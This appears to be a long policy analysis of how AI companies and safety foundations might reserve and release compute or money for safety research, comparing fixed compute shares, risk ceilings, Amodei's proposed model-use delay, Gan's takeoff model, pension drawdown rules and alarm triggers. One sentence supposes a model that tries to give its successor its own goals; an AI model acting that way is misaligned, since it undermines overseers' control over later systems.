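The second option sets two minimum shares of compute. Companies would give at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, so that little harm would result if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise once auditors had worked out how to enforce it.

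Under the third option, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This lag matters most when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one.

The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and no company's estimate could exceed, for example, 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

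It nevertheless argues that a well-run risk limit would work better than fixed shares. If capability research gets a small constant share, most of the time gained by slowing down comes while AI is still relatively weak. The formulas in Gan's model of compute allocation support this. If a company cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 7.7 percent, its models at first improve at 39 percent of the normal pace. By the end of the takeoff period, they improve at 79 percent of the normal pace for that level of capability, because the company's total compute has kept growing. A risk limit would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. It would also reward precautions that a compute share does not measure, such as withdrawing a model that tries to give its successor its own goals.

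But the outcome then depends on the assessors. Companies would press them to report low risks, and the AI Futures Project concedes that building an institution that can resist this is difficult. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A floor of 25 percent is the same for every company. Officials could still take bribes to overlook a breach, but investigators could check a company's safety share against a definite number.

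Fixed shares have loopholes too. A company could sell compute to an outside firm, count it as customer use, and then buy back training data the firm produced with it. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Whether assessors would do better than a fixed minimum share depends on how badly pressure distorts their judgement. The same is true of a manager's discretion. Nobody has tried either assessors or a fixed minimum at an AI company.

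### A wait that ends on a date

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder version of the lag. Congress would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their frontier models to train later ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the wait would apply to much more capable models, that a qualified agency could extend it, and that safety work would be exempt.

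Under this proposal, safety researchers could use the new model in their research for two or three months while capability researchers could not. This temporary reserve would end without anyone having to decide when. But the proposal does not guarantee safety researchers any chips to run the model on.

The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company can make no useful progress until it is allowed to use its newest model. If each generation would otherwise take six months, a 90-day wait adds about 50 percent to that time. If each would take six weeks, the wait roughly triples it. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Adding one year would take at least four 90-day waits.

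Letting the agency extend the wait brings back some discretion. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. That is a fair worry about any regulator, but if the law let the agency lengthen the wait and never shorten it, companies that lobbied the agency could at most keep the wait at the original 60 or 90 days.

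Anthropic already applies a shorter version to itself. According to Freedom Bunker, it keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, again with an exemption for safety work. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### How Gan's model works

None of these proposals includes an estimate of what a fixed share loses in flexibility. Gan estimates this with a model of a single company during the takeoff period. Normally, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With these shares, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

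Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research, then

monthly growth of S = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5)]

At a safety share of 5 percent, the expression in brackets equals 1, so S grows by 0.086 a month. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half comes from dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 percent makes knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

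In this model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Knowledge reduces the *hazard*, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet.

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the newest model, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The first term, h(F), is the danger of running a model for a month. The second is the danger of moving on to a stronger, untested model. If the company slows down, it runs each model for longer, which adds to the first danger, but it still takes the same steps to stronger models. The last factor is the protection that knowledge provides. When S reaches 0.69, a model is half as dangerous as it would be without that knowledge, provided the company moves at the same speed. With a 5 percent safety share, S reaches 0.69 in eight months.

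Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed that chance is 75 percent. Gan takes this figure from the AI Futures Project, which gave it as an example of what assessors might find, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

The 0.086 is no better grounded, because Gan chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent also comes from the AI Futures Project's example, but there it is the result of a risk limit, so treating it as the effect of a one-year pause is another assumption. The model is therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting catastrophe.

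### Why early spending wins

In Gan's main comparison, customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. The table shows the best rules Gan found when all the extra safety compute comes from customers.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent throughout | 75.0 percent |
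| Constant share | 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7 percent |
| Two stages | 25.8 percent, then 5 percent | 52.1 percent |
| Twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5 percent | 51.0 percent |

The last three rules cost customers the same amount and do not slow capability research. The largest improvement, 17.3 percentage points, comes from raising the constant share. Moving the compute earlier with a single switch adds another 5.5 points, while the more complicated twelve-step rule adds only 1.1. A regulator who wants a rule that is easy to remember would lose little by choosing the single switch.

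Early spending does better partly because knowledge reduces the hazard in every month after the company acquires it, so knowledge acquired in the last month has almost no time left to help.

The other reason is that customers lose less when compute is taken from them early, while the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful. According to the formulas in Gan's model, taking one percentage point of compute from customers in month 12 deprives them of about 2.8 times as much service as it would at the start. But safety researchers learn no more from that percentage point than they would have earlier, because Gan assumes that learning depends on safety's share of the chips and not on their number. The two-stage rule uses about 5 percent fewer chip-hours for safety than the constant share, yet leaves less risk.

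"Early" here means roughly the first 12 of 18 months. The two-stage rule switches when capability reaches 0.3 on Gan's scale, which takes that long because progress is slow at first and then accelerates.

Still, customers give up the most under the rule when AI seems least dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that, in the same scenario, the full-speed hazard rises from about 0.5 percent a month to a rate that would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe over one month. A company would have to give a quarter of its chips to safety research at the start, long before most people felt any urgency.

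If it did, the schedule would have a practical advantage that is not included in the model, because safety researchers would already have used most of their compute by the time the pressure to divert it was greatest. A plan that saves the largest release for the final months leaves more compute for other teams to take and gives them more time to argue for it.

### Is late research more valuable?

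The AI Futures Project wants more of the slowdown to come late, because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment. For a similar reason, many donors want to save money for the intelligence explosion. Gan's main model leaves out this possible benefit of waiting, since a month of safety research in the model produces the same protection at the start as at the end.

Gan relaxes this assumption in the second paper by asking when a company should pause capability research for a year and give the freed compute to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff period, pausing immediately is still best. Waiting becomes clearly better only if knowledge from early safety research also loses half its value as models improve. In that case, the best time to start is just after month 9, and the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared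 with 44.8 if it starts immediately.

So even under assumptions that favour waiting, pausing immediately loses only about 3 points. This is weaker support for early spending than it may seem, because the calculation concerns a pause rather than a share of compute, and productivity may rise by far more than the assumed threefold if thousands of AI systems can eventually do safety research. With a larger increase, the AI Futures Project could be right.

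The two approaches also start the floor at different levels. Under Gan's best rules it starts high and falls, while the AI Futures Project would start it at 5 percent and raise it to 25. The two schedules are compatible if the rise happens before the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a floor of 5 to 20 percent now, so that auditors can solve the practical problems in advance. A company could then enter the takeoff period with an already high share.

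### Who should give up the compute?

A minimum share for safety leaves open Gan's main question, which is whether safety's chips should come from customers or from capability research.

Taking the safety compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new model arrives. But it also postpones the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs compute and the company can use it for something else. If customers can use that compute at once, they lose a lot from the delay, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers. If they cannot, the company should also slow capability research. The best constant rule then gives research 40.7 percent of the compute and safety 14.3 percent, leaves customers with their usual 45 percent, and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 54.8 percent. The takeoff period ends a little over a month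 late.

The answer also depends on how much of a company's compute goes to capability research. If the share is above about 64 percent, slowing that research is the better choice even if customers can use all the compute this frees. Paying customers account for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, so Gan concludes that a company like Anthropic should take the extra safety compute from capability research. But the remaining 73 percent or more also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent.

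Managers who are free to choose may prefer to take chips from whichever team complains least. The AI Futures Project's separate floor for customers would remove most of that choice.

### The price of deciding in advance

A company that commits to a fixed share today does not know how well safety research will work. Gan tests how much this matters by imagining 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the main model. In others, knowledge becomes less useful as models improve, or the danger continues after the takeoff period. Three include *spillover*, meaning that safety research also advances capabilities.

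A regulator has to choose one set of constant shares without knowing which of the 13 versions is true, and customers must not lose more than the agreed amount in any of them. For each version, Gan compares the chance of catastrophe under these shares with the chance under the best constant shares for someone who knows that version is true. The difference is the risk added by deciding in advance. Gan then looks for the set of shares that makes the largest added risk across the versions as small as possible.

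In the ten versions without spillover, that rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the informed choice, because even when safety research is weak, the best option is still to give safety about as much compute as customers can spare. Every rule that leaves customers enough compute does badly in that case. If research is only a quarter as productive, the chance of catastrophe is almost 97 percent, and a fully informed regulator restricted to constant shares could not have done better.

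Spillover makes a larger difference. In these versions, a chip used for safety research contributes a fifth as much to capabilities as a chip used for capability research. Extra safety compute therefore brings better models sooner, and customers lose less than the regulator expected. Someone who knew this would have given safety a larger share than the fixed rule does. The rule's worst loss is 5.9 points if customers can use the freed compute at once, or 4.9 points if they cannot.

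In the first case, finding out in advance whether spillover exists would remove the 5.9-point loss, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. Whoever writes a schedule therefore has a reason to let the safety share rise if measurements show substantial spillover. In this test, reviewing how productive safety research has been would rarely change the decision.

The model doesn't include political pressure. Its regulator wants only to reduce the hazard within the agreed limits, and its company obeys the rule and has no interests of its own. The test therefore measures only the loss that occurs because a fixed rule doesn't use information. It doesn't measure how much the rule might help by stopping managers from using the chips for something else.

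The same formulas give a rough estimate of that gain. If managers with discretion let the safety share fall from 14.8 to 11 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the main model rises from 57.7 to about 63 percent. Moving less than 4 percent of the company's compute away from safety therefore does about as much harm as the worst case of spillover. Taking only about a tenth of a percentage point from the safety share would match the 0.15-point loss without spillover.

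That comparison favours fixed rules, but it is incomplete. Gan's informed regulator chooses constant shares once, at the start, whereas a good manager could also change them during the takeoff period as new evidence arrived. The test does not measure the effect of losing that ability, or show whether a two-stage rule would be as reliable as a constant one across all 13 versions. Even when nothing is uncertain, the constant share leaves 6.7 points more risk than the twelve-step rule, so a poorly timed schedule can add more risk than anything the test attributes to missing information.

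### Fix the shares or fix the risk

Uncertainty about safety research affects either the risk or the speed of progress, depending on which rule a regulator chooses. Gan likens this to Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and quantities. A pollution tax fixes the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap does the reverse.

Fixed shares of compute set the length of the takeoff period whether safety research succeeds or fails, because the speed of capability research depends on how many chips it gets. Gan models a version of the AI Futures Project's floors that gives 7.7 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety. These floors always lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. The risk of catastrophe falls sharply if safety research works well, but rises by 5.4 percentage points if it produces nothing, because people are then exposed to each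 dangerous model for longer without learning how to make it safer.

Under a ceiling on the hazard, by contrast, a company has to slow down when safety research disappoints, until it has learned enough to stay below the ceiling. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, so that it causes a 12-month delay if research is as productive as expected. The delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

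Such delays may be impossible to sustain. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. A government that promised to keep the ceiling through a delay of more than four years would face heavy pressure to abandon it, much as Ireland abandoned its pension rule.

A regulator could promise both a ceiling and a maximum delay of 12 months, but only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so the company would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its compute for safety research, which makes about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as expected, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

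The company also needs time and compute to develop its models. Gan describes one schedule that lets the company keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the expected level. The company uses all its compute for safety research for a year. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its compute and give the rest to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent if productivity is at that minimum. But customers get nothing for two and a half years, which few companies could survive without outside money.

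Fixed shares produce less varied results than a ceiling, though they are not always safer. Across ten versions of the safety technology, fixed shares reduced the chance of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a reduction of 74 points to an increase of 24. The ceiling increased the risk in some versions because most of the delay it caused came late, when running each model for another month was most dangerous.

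### A limit that changes with the evidence

A rule can change with circumstances. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap on how far a company may expand or develop a technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap based on what it has learned so far. Some of that knowledge comes from using the technology, and some comes with time, as when a side effect takes years to appear.

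In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, perhaps because it does not bear the full harm of a disaster or because it receives an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

The regulator should set the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and let the company go as slowly as it likes below that. A risk-loving company will normally go as fast as the cap allows. If it holds back, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks, and since the company is keener on risk than everyone else, everyone else would want it to slow down too. Amador and colleagues similarly advise restricting decisions only in the direction of temptation.

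Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only one of the rules with the best worst-case result that the regulator will never have reason to replace. It avoids the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because the regulator would still choose the rule set for the next period when that period arrives.

The equivalent for a safety reserve would be a minimum share of compute that changes with published evidence and that the company may always exceed. If tests showed that new models were more dangerous than expected, the minimum would rise without anyone renegotiating the rule.

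However, the proof assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society. It covers a company with the wrong incentives, but not one that can also influence how the regulator reads the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. An adaptive share therefore avoids some of the waste of a constant one, but a company short of chips can dispute any measurement that could change the share.

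## Where does the comparison with actuarial drawdown rules break down?

Retirees and safety foundations both have to spend a sum of money over a period of unknown length. Actuaries, who calculate the financial effects of risks such as death, have written formulas for this problem for centuries, and universities have their own versions. A board could easily copy one, but the formulas depend on facts about pensioners and universities that mostly aren't true of AI.

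### Five formulas

The US government gives tax advantages to retirement savings and makes savers start withdrawing them in their early seventies. The *required minimum distribution* for a year is

account balance / life-expectancy factor

The factor is 26.5 at age 73, according to eCFR's *Life expectancy and Uniform Lifetime tables*, so a 73-year-old with $1 million must withdraw about $37,700, or 3.8 percent. By age 90 the factor falls to 12.2, which raises the required withdrawal to 8.2 percent of what is left. IRS's *Updated Life Expectancy and Distribution Period Tables* (2020) explains that the rule exists to stop people from putting off their retirement income for too long. It is meant to prevent hoarding and, like the floor that Amador and colleagues recommend, it lets people withdraw more than the minimum.

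A saver can instead buy a *life annuity*, which means paying an insurer a lump sum in exchange for a fixed income for life. The yearly income is the price divided by an annuity factor:

annuity factor = p₁/(1 + r) + p₂/(1 + r)² + p₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here r is the interest rate and pₜ is the chance that the buyer will still be alive in t years. If r is zero, the factor is close to the buyer's life expectancy. That is 22.9 years for a 65-year-old in the US table, so $1 million would buy about $43,700 a year before the insurer's costs. With a positive interest rate, the income would be higher.

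In the 1990s the financial planner William Bengen studied how much retirees without an annuity could safely withdraw. Under his *4 percent rule*, they take 4 percent of their starting balance in the first year and then raise that amount with inflation, whatever the market does. A retiree with $1 million takes $40,000, then $41,200 if prices rise by 3 percent. Bengen tested the rule on past US returns and considered it safe if the money lasted 30 years. He raised the rate to 4.5 percent in 2006 and 4.7 percent in 2021, according to The Daily Upside's *The Father of the 4% Rule Has New Ideas About Retirement Income*.

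Jonathan Guyton and William Klinger proposed starting with larger withdrawals and adjusting them later. In a simple version of their *guardrails*, a retiree who starts by withdrawing 5 percent sets limits a fifth above and below that rate, at 6 and 4 percent. If the withdrawal rises above 6 percent of the current balance, the retiree cuts it by 10 percent, and if it falls below 4 percent, raises it by 10 percent. If a $1 million balance falls to $800,000, the original $50,000 withdrawal is 6.25 percent of what remains, so the next withdrawal is $45,000.

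Universities expect to exist forever. The economist James Tobin wrote in 1974 that trustees are "guardians of the future against the claims of the present", which in practice means spending no more than the return after inflation. If investments earn 8 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, a university can spend about 5 percent a year indefinitely. Many universities also smooth their payouts. Yale's spending in a given year, according to the Yale Daily News, is

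0.8 × last year's spending + 0.2 × target rate × endowment value two years earlier

An endowment that stayed at $10 billion would pay out $525 million a year at the 5.25 percent target reported in the Yale Daily News' *Yale's endowment, explained*.

### What is left when the event arrives

Suppose a foundation is preparing for a critical event after which its money can no longer help, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard h is the same at every moment, and the event is as likely to come within three years as later. Then

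h = ln 2 / 3 = 0.23 a year

If the foundation steadily spends a fraction d of its remaining balance per year and earns no return, it still has a share e^(−dT) of its money after T years. Averaged over all the dates when the event might come, the share it has already spent by then is

d / (d + h)

Spending 4 percent a year uses about 15 percent of the reserve, on average, by the time the event arrives. Spending 35 percent a year, the top of Cook and Corlouer's range, uses about 60 percent. The table gives these averages for three median arrival times.

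| Spending per year | Median of 1 year | Median of 3 years | Median of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 5 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 percent | 13 | 30 | 59 |
| 23 percent | 25 | 50 | 77 |
| 35 percent | 34 | 60 | 83 |

The closest equivalent to a required minimum distribution would divide the balance by the expected wait until the event. With a constant hazard h and a median wait of three years, the expected wait is 1/h, or 4.3 years, so the foundation would spend at a rate of 23 percent a year. A pensioner's divisor falls with age, but the foundation's would stay at 4.3 however many years passed without the event. Because the spending rate d always equals h, on average half the money would remain when the event occurred, however soon or late it was expected.

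Investment returns don't change this proportion. If the reserve grows at a steady rate, the average amount spent and the average amount left over rise by the same factor.

To have spent 90 percent on average, the foundation would need to spend at nine times the hazard rate, using up half of its remaining balance every four months. Grantees could not absorb money that quickly. Even at 23 percent a year, a foundation with $10 billion would spend about $2 billion in its first year, twice what all AI safety nonprofits now spend. Actuarial formulas don't include a limit on how fast money can be put to use, because pensioners can always use their pensions.

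The result is less bad if the event is the start of takeoff, because the foundation can release the rest over the following months. A slow yearly draw may be reasonable for a foundation with a reliable trigger for that release, but a foundation without one would reach the event with most of its money unspent.

### One event instead of many lives

An insurer doesn't need to know when any particular customer will die. If 10,000 customers each have a 4 percent chance of dying this year, between 340 and 460 of them will almost certainly die. The customers who die early leave money for those who live long. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report* describes this transfer as the purpose of pension insurance.

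Ten safety foundations cannot pool their risk in this way, because they are all waiting for the same event. It will affect them all on the same day, so none will leave money that another can still use.

Insurers also have records of past deaths. The IRS built its factors from a study of how long annuity buyers had lived, then projected the results to 2022. Its previous tables, from 2002, had overestimated how fast death rates would fall, especially for people in their nineties. But the update 18 years later raised the factor for a 72-year-old only from 25.6 to 27.4, which lowered the required withdrawal from 3.9 to 3.6 percent.

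AI forecasts are much less stable than the life expectancies used in actuarial drawdown rules. A foundation that divided its balance by the expected number of years until an AI milestone would have divided by about 18 under the 2022 Metaculus forecast and by about 1 under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. The two forecasts concern slightly different milestones.

With only one history to learn from, a foundation can also draw the wrong lesson from quiet years. Suppose it thinks the median time to the event is equally likely to be one year or ten. After one year without the event, the chance that the shorter median is right falls to 35 percent, and after three years to 13 percent. A board that learned only from the absence of the event would therefore spend more slowly each year, even as AI became more capable. It needs evidence about AI itself, which is unlike the data in a mortality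 table.

### Spending that changes the odds

Pension payments barely affect when a pensioner dies, so an actuary can estimate the risk of death first and choose the payments afterwards. AI safety grants are meant to reduce the risk from AI, so an estimate of that risk has to account for the planned grants.

Suppose that spending 35 percent a year cuts the hazard in the example by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12. The median wait doubles to six years, and the average share spent before the event rises from 60 to 75 percent. The spending has then given the foundation more time as well as research. An actuarial calculation that treats the hazard as fixed leaves out the extra time, so it makes saving look better than it is.

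If a foundation divides its balance by the expected wait, halving the hazard cuts its spending rate from 23 to 12 percent. If the hazard fell because of the grants, it may rise again when they shrink. A safety reserve is more like a fire-prevention budget than a pension. A city decides how many sprinklers to install by estimating how much damage they will prevent, and it doesn't remove them after a year with few fires.

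### Needs, prices and returns

A retiree's grocery bills and a university's payroll change slowly, so steady payments suit both. But the foundation with $10 billion might need to raise its spending from $700 million a year to $555 million a month when the takeoff period starts. Yale's formula would smooth away most of that increase.

Bengen's rule and Tobin's principle are both meant to preserve purchasing power, measured by consumer prices. A safety foundation mostly buys researchers' time and chip-hours, whose prices need not follow consumer prices. Preserving the capital makes no sense for a reserve of chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a cluster that is 5 percent of the total today will be less than 0.1 percent in three years.

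The comparison also breaks down for investment returns. The approaching deaths of an insurer's customers do not make its bonds soar in value, but AI shares may soar because AI is becoming more powerful, and therefore more dangerous. A foundation's shares could, for example, rise from $10 billion to $40 billion in a single year for this reason.

Under Yale's formula, the next year's payout would stay at $525 million. The following year's would be $840 million, only 2.1 percent of the new balance. Bengen's rule would still release about $400 million, or 1 percent. The guardrails would at least raise spending, but only by 10 percent, so a foundation that had been spending $500 million would spend $550 million after its balance had quadrupled.

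Shares that rise with the danger could help the foundation, because it would have more money when it needs more. But this helps only if its schedule releases the money in time, and all three formulas are designed to respond slowly to gains.

### Two ways to fail

Bengen counted a retirement plan as a failure if the money ran out within 30 years, but not if the retiree died after five years with a fortune in the bank. A safety foundation fails if it runs out of money before the critical event, and also if it has money left over afterward, because that money has bought no protection.

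Insurers play safe by assuming that annuity customers will live a long time. Two commenters asked the IRS to use a mortality table with this kind of margin, and the IRS refused because annuity buyers already live longer than most people. It is harder to say what a cautious assumption is for a foundation, because assuming a late event protects it against running out, while assuming an early one protects it against spending too late. A board that asks its advisers for "conservative" forecasts therefore has to tell them which mistake it fears more.

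Required minimum distributions come closest to what a safety reserve needs, because they limit how long people can keep money in a tax-favoured account. But they don't require people to spend it. A retiree can put the withdrawal into an ordinary investment account, and a foundation could similarly meet a payout target by moving money into another fund that doesn't spend it.

### Sweden's automatic brake

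Even when the actuarial assumptions are sound, a government may not accept the results. Sweden's public pension system uses workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners, and raises pensions roughly in line with average wages. If the number of workers falls, those contributions may not cover what the system has promised. Each year the authorities therefore calculate a *balance ratio*:

(contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

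The contribution asset is one year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying a contribution and receiving the resulting pension, about 32 years. The buffer fund is a reserve of investments. When the ratio falls below 1, an automatic balancing mechanism, or "brake", slows the growth of pensions and of workers' pension accounts. For example, with a ratio of 0.99 and wage growth of 4 percent, the accounts grow by 1.04 × 0.99 − 1, or 2.96 percent. Once the ratio recovers, pensions and accounts grow faster to make up for the earlier slowdown.

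Sweden chose an automatic pension formula because its designers considered it unwise to rely on forward-looking rules that needed human judgement. Settergren (2019) writes in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism* that they thought such rules would probably break down under political pressure if pensions had to fall. The pension system's accounts use only past data and, once the method is fixed, are "untouched by human minds".

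The stock market crash of 2008 was the formula's first test. The buffer fund lost 21.3 percent and the balance ratio fell to 0.9672. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, reports that pensions were due to fall by 4.6 percent in 2010. Slow wage growth accounted for 1.3 points of this and the brake for the rest. The ratio was published in March 2009, and the five parties behind the pension reform began discussing a change almost immediately. By October, before the brake had reduced anyone's pension, parliament had passed a law that valued the buffer fund at its three-year average instead of its current market price, which raised the ratio to 0.9826.

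| Projected change in pensions, percent | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | −4.6 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Softened formula | −3.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 |

Averaging the ratio mostly delayed the losses. By 2012, pensions would be 5.5 percent below their 2009 level under the original formula and 6.2 percent below it under the new one. Several government agencies objected that averaging would make the ratio a less accurate measure of the system's finances. A foundation's board could soften its own schedule just as quietly by changing how it values its shares instead of changing the payout percentage.

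Politicians also softened the cuts from outside the pension system. According to the Swedish Pensions Agency, pensions became an issue in the 2010 election campaign, and pensioners got a tax cut. Settergren adds that lower taxes offset some or all of the loss each time the brake reduced pensions, in 2010, 2011 and 2014. The formula didn't change, but taxpayers bore part of the cost it had assigned to pensioners. An AI company could similarly meet a compute floor while moving its best safety researchers to product work.

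This was still a much better result than Ireland's. The pension system returned to a small surplus by the end of 2010, which the Swedish Pensions Agency attributes to the cuts. The original design also had a fault. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, point out that slow wage growth and a low balance ratio tend to occur together because they share many causes. They calculate that applying the brake to only a fifth of wage growth would have reduced the 2010 cut from about 4.5 percent to 1.9 percent, although the brake might then have had to stay on longer. So parliament was partly yielding to pressure and partly repairing a formula not designed for a deep recession.

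For more than twenty years, Sweden's pension formula responded automatically to shortfalls but not to surpluses. At the end of 2024 the balance ratio was 1.1695, and the buffer fund would have had to lose about 89 percent of its value to trigger the brake, according to European Pensions' *75-year projections confirm long-term financial stability of Swedish income pension system*. In 2026 parliament added a "gas" mechanism, which will distribute part of the surplus when the ratio exceeds 1.15. It first applies in 2027, according to the pensions magazine IPE.

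### What a safety reserve can borrow

Smoothing payouts helps when a reserve loses value, because grantees have salaries to pay and cannot easily rehire people they have dismissed, but it does harm when the reserve or the danger grows quickly. A foundation could therefore limit how fast its payouts fall, perhaps to 10 percent a year, and let them rise as fast as good projects allow. The limit would also restrain boards that react to losses as nervously as some university boards have.

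Guardrails work better if they limit the payout itself instead of triggering a 10 percent adjustment. The Unitarian Universalist Association's *Endowment Payout Policy* gives 70 percent weight to last year's spending, adjusted for inflation, and 30 percent to a target of 4.5 percent of the endowment's average value over four quarters. It also keeps total spending between 4 and 6 percent of that average. Suppose the foundation whose shares rose to $40 billion had been spending $450 million a year. Ignoring inflation, the weighted formula alone would give $855 million once the four-quarter average reached $40 billion, but the 4 percent minimum would raise that to $1.6 billion. A safety reserve would need a higher minimum, such as the 7 percent suggested earlier, and a shorter averaging period.

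Any schedule that depends on forecasts needs regular review. The IRS expects to review its factors after ten years or when a new study of annuity buyers' mortality appears, whichever comes first. A foundation could use both kinds of trigger, but it would need to move faster. The IRS's latest factors took effect in January 2022, more than three years after the August 2018 presidential order that prompted the review. In the hazard example, the critical event would more likely than not have arrived within that time. A review every six months, with a deadline for acting on it, would suit a safety reserve better.

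The people who want the money should not calculate how much the schedule releases. In Sweden, the pensions agency calculates the balance ratio and the government confirms it, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Mathematical description of the balance ratio*. An outside certifier could do the same for a foundation by checking its share valuation and the arithmetic of each payout. It would have to work faster than the Swedish system, which did not apply the ratio for the end of 2008 until January 2010. A year's delay would use up two-thirds of an 18-month takeoff. The certifier could also confirm that the board had used the AI forecast named in its schedule, but it could not check that forecast against thousands of earlier cases, as an actuary can with death records.

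## What could trigger a release, and how do triggers fail?

Officials can calculate Sweden's balance ratio from existing accounts. A foundation or company that wants to release a reserve when AI reaches some stage has to choose its own measurement, perhaps years before anyone knows what the critical period will look like.

### What a trigger has to measure

A schedule that releases $10 billion "when AI becomes dangerous" would not work, because people would disagree about when that had happened. Two people with the same evidence should agree on whether a trigger has been met. The answer has to come early enough for grantees to hire people and buy compute. People who gain or lose from the release should not be able to change the measurement, and someone with no stake in the money should settle doubtful cases. The trigger should also track the need for safety work itself, not just something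 that tends to accompany it.

It is hard to find a trigger that is easy to check, hard to tamper with, and tied to how dangerous AI is. A fixed date meets the first two conditions but not the third. A panel of experts could estimate the danger directly, but outsiders couldn't easily check the estimate, and companies would lobby the panel.

Insurers call the gap between what a trigger measures and what the policyholder needs *basis risk*. For example, a farmer's insurance might pay out when a weather station records less than 50 millimetres of rain in a month. If rain falls on the station but not on the farm 20 kilometres away, the farmer can lose the whole crop and get nothing. The farmer may also get a payment after a good harvest. In the earlier comparison of rules with a manager's discretion, basis risk was (1 − q)V, the part of the variation in need that the trigger failed to follow.

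### An alarm that is usually wrong

Even a good measurement can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose a foundation wants to know whether the takeoff period has begun, and that the chance of it beginning in any given month is 3 percent. The foundation's alarm goes off in 90 percent of the months when takeoff begins and in 5 percent of the months when it doesn't. The chance that an alarm is right is then

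(0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97) = 0.36

Out of 1,000 such months, takeoff would begin in 30, and the alarm would go off in 27 of those. It would also go off in about 49 of the other 970, so nearly two in three alarms would be false.

Releasing the money after such an alarm is still the better choice if missing a real takeoff does more than 1.8 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. But the foundation can spend its reserve only once. In three years without a takeoff, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84 percent, so a foundation that released everything at the first alarm would probably have nothing left when a takeoff came.

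A second measurement with the same error rates helps a lot, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

| When the alarm goes off | Takeoffs caught in their first month | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a false alarm in three quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| When either measurement crosses its threshold | 99 percent | 24 percent | 98 percent |
| When one chosen measurement does | 90 percent | 36 percent | 84 percent |
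| When both do | 81 percent | 91 percent | 9 percent |

The foundation could use both the sensitive alarm and the reliable one by releasing 10 percent of what remains whenever one measurement crosses its threshold, and everything else when both do. In three quiet years it could expect three or four small releases, leaving about 70 percent of the reserve. The other 30 percent or so would have paid for safety work, and a minimum payout of 7 percent a year would have released two-thirds as much anyway. The small releases would also give grantees time to grow before the large one.

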